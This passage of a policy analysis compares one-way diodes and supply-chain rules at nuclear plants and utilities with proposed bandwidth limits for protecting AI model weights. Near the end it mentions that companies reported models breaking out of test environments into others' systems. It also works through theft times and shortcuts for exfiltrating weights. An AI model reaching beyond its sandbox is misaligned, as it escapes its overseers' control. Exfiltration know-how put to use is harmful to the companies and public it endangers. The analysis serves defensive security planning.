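NERC's non-binding *Product Security Sourcing Guide* (2023) recommends a more thorough approach. A buyer should ask for lists of a product's software and hardware components, and test for itself whether an attacker could break into any off-the-shelf ones. A buyer that accepts a vendor's written assurances should have a contractual right to check them. The vendor should also have to report a change of ownership or a security incident. These steps suit a gateway, whose proxies are ordinary computers. A bare optical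 diode has little or no software to list, so the buyer mainly needs to know how it is built.

CIP-010 also requires utilities to check certain software before installing it. Under Part 1.6 of the standard's first requirement, a utility must verify the software's source and confirm that nobody has altered the files, if the supplier provides a way to do so, such as a digital signature. NERC listed Part 1.6 among the supply-chain rules in its 2019 answers to questions from utilities. The check would stop a fake update from a criminal's website, but not a malicious update that attackers had slipped into the vendor's own release, as happened with SolarWinds, because the signature would be genuine.

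Finally, an auditor reviews the utility's plan and the records showing that it followed the plan. The auditor might have no reason to object to a poor diode if the utility chose it carefully and documented every step. The auditor may examine more closely whether the gateway removes external routable connectivity.

#### FERC's 2025 supply-chain order

FERC decided in September 2025 that these rules were too weak. FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions* (2025), the text of Order 912, directs NERC to set a maximum time between a utility's first assessment of a product and its installation. Suppose a utility assesses a gateway in 2024, stores it as a spare and installs it in 2029. Before then, a foreign company buys the vendor and researchers find a serious flaw in the proxy software. The current standards do not require the utility to reassess the gateway before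 installing it. Under the order, the utility would have to reassess it if the time limit had passed.

Utilities would also have to reassess vendors periodically during a contract, and record, track and respond to the risks they find. They could choose how to respond and would not have to renegotiate the contract. FERC extended the supply-chain rules to less important devices on the same protected network, but not to low-impact sites. FERC did not choose the time limit. The Bonneville Power Administration supported 36 months if the vendor had not changed. Trade associations worried that a fixed limit could delay emergency repairs with spare parts, but FERC did not expect it to harm reliability.

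FERC had also proposed that utilities check whether the information they get from vendors is complete and accurate. NERC and Amazon Web Services supported this, while public power companies and trade associations opposed it. Opponents asked how a utility could prove to an auditor that it had checked enough and pointed out that many utilities have too little bargaining power to make a vendor answer. FERC held a workshop in March 2025 and then dropped the proposal, although it agreed that accepting vendors' answers without checking them was a security risk.

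The public power companies suggested that NERC or the government approve a common set of security protocols for vendors, which would have been a step towards central approval. FERC did not order this, but encouraged NERC to consider a central place for sharing information about vendors. NERC's new standards are due in March 2027 or some time in the following months. The order gives NERC 18 months, but its passages differ on whether that period starts on the date of issue or on the effective date, which is at least two months later.

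### Certificates and laboratory tests

Buyers can also use voluntary evidence, which may save them some of this work. Each kind answers a different question:

| Evidence | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria certificate | Whether a particular version of a product meets a written set of security claims | Features outside those claims, later versions, and the cabling at the site |
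| ISA/IEC 62443-4-1 certificate | How the vendor designs, tests and updates its products | Whether a particular diode is really one-way |
| ISA/IEC 62443-4-2 certificate | Security functions of a component, such as logins, logs and boundary protection | How the buyer sets it up, and physical one-way flow unless the assessor tests for it |
| Independent audit of the vendor | The vendor's own security practices | The design of the product |
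| Laboratory test | Whatever the laboratory was asked to test | Everything else, including differences between the test unit and the delivered one |

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a licensed laboratory evaluates a product and a national body issues the certificate. The vendor normally writes the security target, the document that lists the claims to be evaluated. For a diode, the most important claim is that no information can pass from the receiving side to the sending side. A buyer should check whether the security target includes this claim and whether it covers the proxy software or only the optical hardware. The certificate's assurance level, from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the claims. A high level for a narrow claim may be just what a diode buyer wants, but it does not show whether the gateway copies a historian reliably.

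ISA/IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. *NERC CIP and ISA/IEC 62443 Comparative Analysis* (Briggs, Muehrcke and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the CIP standards and recommends that utilities use 62443 certificates when buying equipment. The paper counts 62 technical requirements in the CIP standards and finds that certified products can support 59. Two of the three exceptions concern remote users, who cannot log in through an outward diode anyway. The third concerns backup communications between control centres.

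The comparison is useful for finding the relevant sections of each standard, but it overstates what a certificate proves. For example, a certified device may be able to block unnecessary traffic, but CIP requires the utility to actually block it. Briggs and colleagues also write that an assessment under 62443-4-1 can verify 100% of the CIP-013 controls they examined, though they concede in a footnote that the parts on vendors' access belong to another standard, 62443-2-4, which covers service providers. That affects two of the six topics in the CIP-013 plan. Two of the paper's four authors represented an alliance set up by the International Society of Automation, which helps write the 62443 standards, so they had an interest in promoting the certificates.

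Laboratory tests can be closer to what a diode buyer needs to know, if they test the property the buyer cares about. Story and den Besten's tests are good evidence about packet loss, but a buyer worried about a hidden return path would need a laboratory to examine the optics and try to send signals backwards.

NERC advises utilities not to rely too heavily on certificates. *Vendor Risk Management Lifecycle* (2019) suggests that a buyer ask the vendor where a certificate answers each of the buyer's questions, and follow up on any left unanswered. It also warns that insisting on certification may raise prices or lead a vendor to refuse the sale. A large utility can take these risks more easily than a small one.

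The government does more of this work for the buyer when a product will connect classified networks. An office of the National Security Agency maintains a baseline list of "cross-domain" products, which control the movement of data between networks with different levels of secrecy. Laboratories test each product against the government's requirements before it is listed, and agencies are expected to choose from the list. Each agency must still authorise its own installation, because a listed product can be set up badly or bypassed by another cable. Power companies have no equivalent list of tested products.

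### Speed, cost and the risk of a bad device

A nuclear plant or utility can buy a new diode as soon as it has finished its own checks. This made it easier for nuclear plants to meet the December 2012 isolation deadline. If the NRC had needed to set up a testing programme first and wait for products to pass, the deadline would probably have slipped. Buyers can also install software patches without waiting for a government laboratory to test the new version.

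The savings are smaller than they look, because each buyer repeats much of the same work. If 40 utilities each spent 100 hours assessing the same gateway, they would use 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's time. The vendor would also have to answer 40 questionnaires. Owl claims in its brochure that diodes can cut the administrative work of CIP compliance by as much as 30 to 40%, but does not show how it calculated this or whether it subtracted the work of choosing the product.

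Buyers also carry most of the regulatory risk. If a nuclear plant's diode turned out to have a return path, the plant could be in breach of its licence condition even if the vendor had lied. A utility with the same problem could find that it had external routable connectivity and had failed for years to meet the requirements that apply to it. Either buyer might recover some money under its contract with the vendor, depending on the buyer's bargaining power and whether the vendor is still in business. The public would suffer the harm from a serious attack.

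This gives buyers good reason to be careful, but they need the skill to check a product. A large nuclear operator may employ engineers who can examine an optical circuit, while a small utility may have to rely on the vendor's brochure. Every customer needs to know whether a particular model can carry data backwards, so it makes little sense for each to investigate separately. A shared laboratory test of the hardware, with published results, would help small buyers the most and would rarely need repeating, because the optics seldom change. The proxy software would need more frequent checks, and each site would still have to trace its own cables.

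## What the two regimes imply for rules on outbound links at AI companies

A power plant's outward diode lets readings leave and keeps commands from coming in. An AI company guarding its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, instead needs to limit what goes out, because someone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without the company's safeguards.

If an AI company copied the nuclear plant design, a dishonest employee or malicious software already on the network could still send the model weights out through the diode. The lack of a return path would hardly slow the thief, who could send everything twice to make up for lost packets.

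An inward diode lets data in but not out. Armed forces already use inward diodes to protect secrets, and they would suit some of an AI company's systems, but not a system that answers customers, because it has to send its answers out.

### Slowing a theft down

A model's weights take up far more space than any one answer it gives, so a company can limit an outbound link to a speed that lets answers out but makes stealing the weights slow. The theft takes as long as the file's size divided by the link's speed. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

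At the higher speed, a thief could start after the staff went home and finish before midnight. The lower speed would stretch the transfer to 93 days, giving the company more time to notice. Using only part of the link to hide among normal traffic would take even longer. The thief could cut the 93 days to 23 by first storing each weight in half a byte, though this would probably make the copy somewhat worse.

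Whether such a limit is practical depends on how much the company has to send. Suppose a service sends a billion answers a day, each about 500 words long, or 3,000 bytes. That is three terabytes a day, three times the size of the model, and requires an average speed of about 280 megabits per second. A single link limited to that speed could carry all the answers, but it could also carry the model's weights out in eight hours.

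The company could instead divide the service among 1,000 separate clusters, each with its own copy of the model and its own link. Each link would need only 0.28 megabits per second on average, and stealing the weights through one of them would take about 11 months. An attacker who controlled all 1,000 clusters could take a different piece from each and still finish in eight hours. A real service would need higher limits for busy hours and for images, so it would get less protection than these figures suggest.

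Development systems are easier to protect. Researchers bring in a lot of code and data, but much of what they need to send out is small, such as test scores and charts. A company could bring material in over a fast inward diode and send results out over a separate link whose hardware limits it to a low speed. If no results had to leave over the network, the diode alone would be enough. The speed limit should be in the hardware because an attacker who takes over a network switch can change a limit set in its software. A diode is safer than a firewall for the same reason.

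### Existing controls and proposals

The idea of graded security for weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), where the research organisation RAND set out five security levels. RAND warned that if models improved quickly, protecting them would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later proposed a national effort to reach the highest level, SL5.

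Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted limits on outbound traffic in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls" among the measures protecting the weights of Claude Opus 4, along with a requirement for two people to authorise certain actions. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to remove the weights before the company noticed, which implies that the limits were not yet that low.

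Anthropic designed the measures against attackers who do not work for a state, and its policy at the time put sophisticated insiders out of scope. In *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Crouse (2025) described the measures more broadly, as meant to stop "anyone" from stealing the full weights. Anthropic also reserved the right to change the measures, or to turn them off if it determined that a model did not need them.

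*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force whose technical group includes security engineers from AI companies. It builds on the same federal catalogue of security controls that the NRC adapted for nuclear plants in 2010. Its threat model is an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

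Under the draft, a company trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so even an undetected thief cannot remove the weights in a useful amount of time. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

This design suits a company that mainly uses its models for its own research, which is the task force's primary case. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the speed limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The service with a billion answers a day would not meet that condition unless the company divided it up. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less out of the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They have not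 yet proposed a specific limit.

### What the White House accord requires

The most prominent American commitment of 2026 is the accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

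1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), lists cybersecurity among the areas where companies should monitor their models. None of the accord's four layers mentions weight theft or network equipment. An auditor could therefore find that every control the accord calls for works at a company that doesn't limit outbound traffic.

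In early December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held their first board committee meetings. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

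The accord doesn't mention weights, but its clause on hacking is still relevant to one-way links. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and in four of Anthropic's cases the models got into other organisations' systems. A speed limit would not prevent this, because the commands needed to break into a computer are tiny compared with a model's weights. A 1-megabit-per-second link can carry about 125,000 characters of commands every second. An inward diode would block them, as long as the test network had no other connection.

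A company could therefore choose a diode to meet the accord's first layer, just as nuclear plants chose diodes to meet a rule that didn't mention them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce something like the industry template that put diodes into nuclear plants' security plans.

### Comparing the features

Nuclear plants did not adopt one-way boundaries because of the rule's wording alone, and AI companies have only a few of the other features that led to them:

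| Feature | Nuclear plants | Utilities | AI companies in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | NRC operating licence | No licence from NERC, but mandatory standards | No federal licence for holding weights |
| Approved plan | NRC approves it and makes it binding | None | Companies write and change their own policies |
| Staged deadlines | Seven interim milestones, including isolation, then the full programme | Start dates for each standard | Dates for teams, auditors and internal standards, none for network equipment |
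| Inspectors | NRC staff | Auditors from regional bodies | Auditors that each company chooses and hires |
| Scope definition | Functions named in the rule, with assets identified by the plant | Detailed criteria and definitions | "Frontier models" in the accord, with no definition of protected weights |
| Product acceptance | Plant does its own checks | Utility does its own checks | Company does its own checks |

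The most important difference is that AI companies have no equivalent of the licence that makes a nuclear plant's plan enforceable. An AI company can write an equally detailed policy and later weaken it without anyone's approval. The executive order of June 2026 did not change this. It lets the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

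Congress could create a licence, or the government could try to use a power it already has. The Institute for Law & AI considers the Defense Production Act, export rules and conditions on federal funding among the more promising sources of authority over AI, and the Atomic Energy Act, which authorizes the NRC's licences, less promising. A funding condition would be the simplest substitute for a licence condition, but it would bind only companies that accepted the funding.

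The SL5 draft could do part of what NEI's template did for nuclear plants, because it gives companies a common design and leaves them to fill in details such as the speed limit. NRC staff compared each nuclear plan with the agency's own guide before approving it, whereas under the SL5 draft a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question.

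The accord's deadlines resemble the nuclear milestones only superficially. The nuclear schedule required a one-way device, which an inspector could check for. The accord's nearest equivalent is the January 2027 deadline for minimum internal standards, which a company could meet with a document. A comparable milestone would require a hardware speed limit or an inward-only diode on every link out of a development network that holds model weights.

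#### Auditors and definitions

The accord brings in outside assessors, which the nuclear industry's voluntary programme did not do before 2009. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the biggest risks. It may also depend on the company for its next contract, whereas an NRC inspector does not depend on the plant for one. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these rules.

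*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the White House's AI task force had also told companies to report incidents. Such reports would probably reveal more about models that escape a test network than about slow thefts of weights, which a company may never notice.

Judging by the grid standards, definitions could cause the most trouble. The SL5 draft applies to "covered models", and each company sets the capability threshold that makes a model covered. Utilities could once decide in a similar way which of their sites were critical, but they listed too few, so FERC approved fixed criteria. An AI company would have an even stronger reason to set the threshold high, because a covered model is slower and more expensive to work with.

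A rule would also need to specify which copies of a model's weights it covers. Companies save versions of a model during training, make smaller versions that cost less to run, and may keep copies on rented computers. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft published by Representative Jay Obernolte, includes companies under common control in its definition of affiliates. A rule using that kind of definition could cover weights held by a sister company, but it would not automatically cover those held by an unrelated cloud provider.

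The lack of an approved product list is the least serious gap, since nuclear plants and utilities bought diodes without one. Checking a speed limit may be easier than checking a diode, if the hardware is simple. An old type of serial port that cannot run faster than 115 kilobits per second needs little explanation, and sending one terabyte through it would take more than two years. A modern switch with a programmable limit would need the same scrutiny as a firewall. In either case, someone still has to check for other cables that could carry data out.

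### The case for a mandate

RAND researchers writing about the government's role note that some companies have made voluntary security commitments, but that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation. A company that slows its own links bears the whole burden, while much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. The company may also lag behind competitors that don't slow theirs. A mandate would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered.

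Waiting could also make protection harder to add. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that companies must plan years in advance, such as building secure facilities and persuading chip makers to add security features. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that sites used to train frontier models are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. It also argues that these sites face threats from capable states and insiders. Ordinary commercial caution may not be enough against such attackers.

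A speed limit on outbound links is easy to check, because an inspector can connect test equipment to a link and measure its top speed in minutes. Judging whether monitoring software would notice a clever thief takes much longer, and the answer may change with the next software update. Diodes had a similar advantage over firewalls at nuclear plants, and this ease of inspection is the best reason to require hardware instead of a general duty to prevent theft.

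### The case against a mandate

AI companies change their networks much faster than power plants do. A nuclear plant can leave a diode in place for more than a decade because it sends out much the same readings every year. An AI company may add thousands of computers in a few months, and its researchers may need to move different data. If AI companies needed prior approval for every change that weakened a boundary, as nuclear plants do, the regulator would need staff who could answer in days.

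Training one model across several sites would be especially difficult because the sites have to exchange large updates. At 1 megabit per second, a one-terabyte update would take 93 days, as long as a theft of the same size. Thiergart and colleagues say such training may be infeasible under their limit. As a speculative alternative, they suggest carrying updates between sites on physical media once a day. A company that already trains this way would probably have to redesign its methods or put all the computers in one place.

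Most of the cost would come from moving tools and staff behind the boundary and from delays to research, not from the hardware. RAND researchers discussing the government's role warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers. A large company could spread the cost over many projects more easily than a small one.

The small number of sites weakens the case for a general rule. Many nuclear plants could use the same template, but the White House accord has six signatories with very different businesses. The government could negotiate a separate plan with each of them, and a general rule might describe whichever company's network its drafters knew best. But inspections would be easier with so few companies, and the six plans could still have the same minimum requirements.

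A mandate could also give false assurance. One terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a company that limits its network links still has to search people and control portable media. Some nuclear plants isolated their control systems but neglected thumb drives and laptops. The SL5 draft could make this problem worse because it moves the largest transfers onto physical media. Encryption protects those media only if the thief does not also get the key.

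Some secrets are too small to protect by limiting the rate of outbound data. In a report on algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, RAND researchers note that such insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A competitor can also use a model's answers to train a similar one without obtaining the weights.

These objections apply more strongly to a rule that treats the hardware as sufficient than to a narrow requirement for it. The grid standards waive background checks at some plants with diodes, but a rule for AI companies could keep the controls on people and portable media regardless of the hardware installed. It could also start with development networks, where a low speed limit would interfere least with serving customers.
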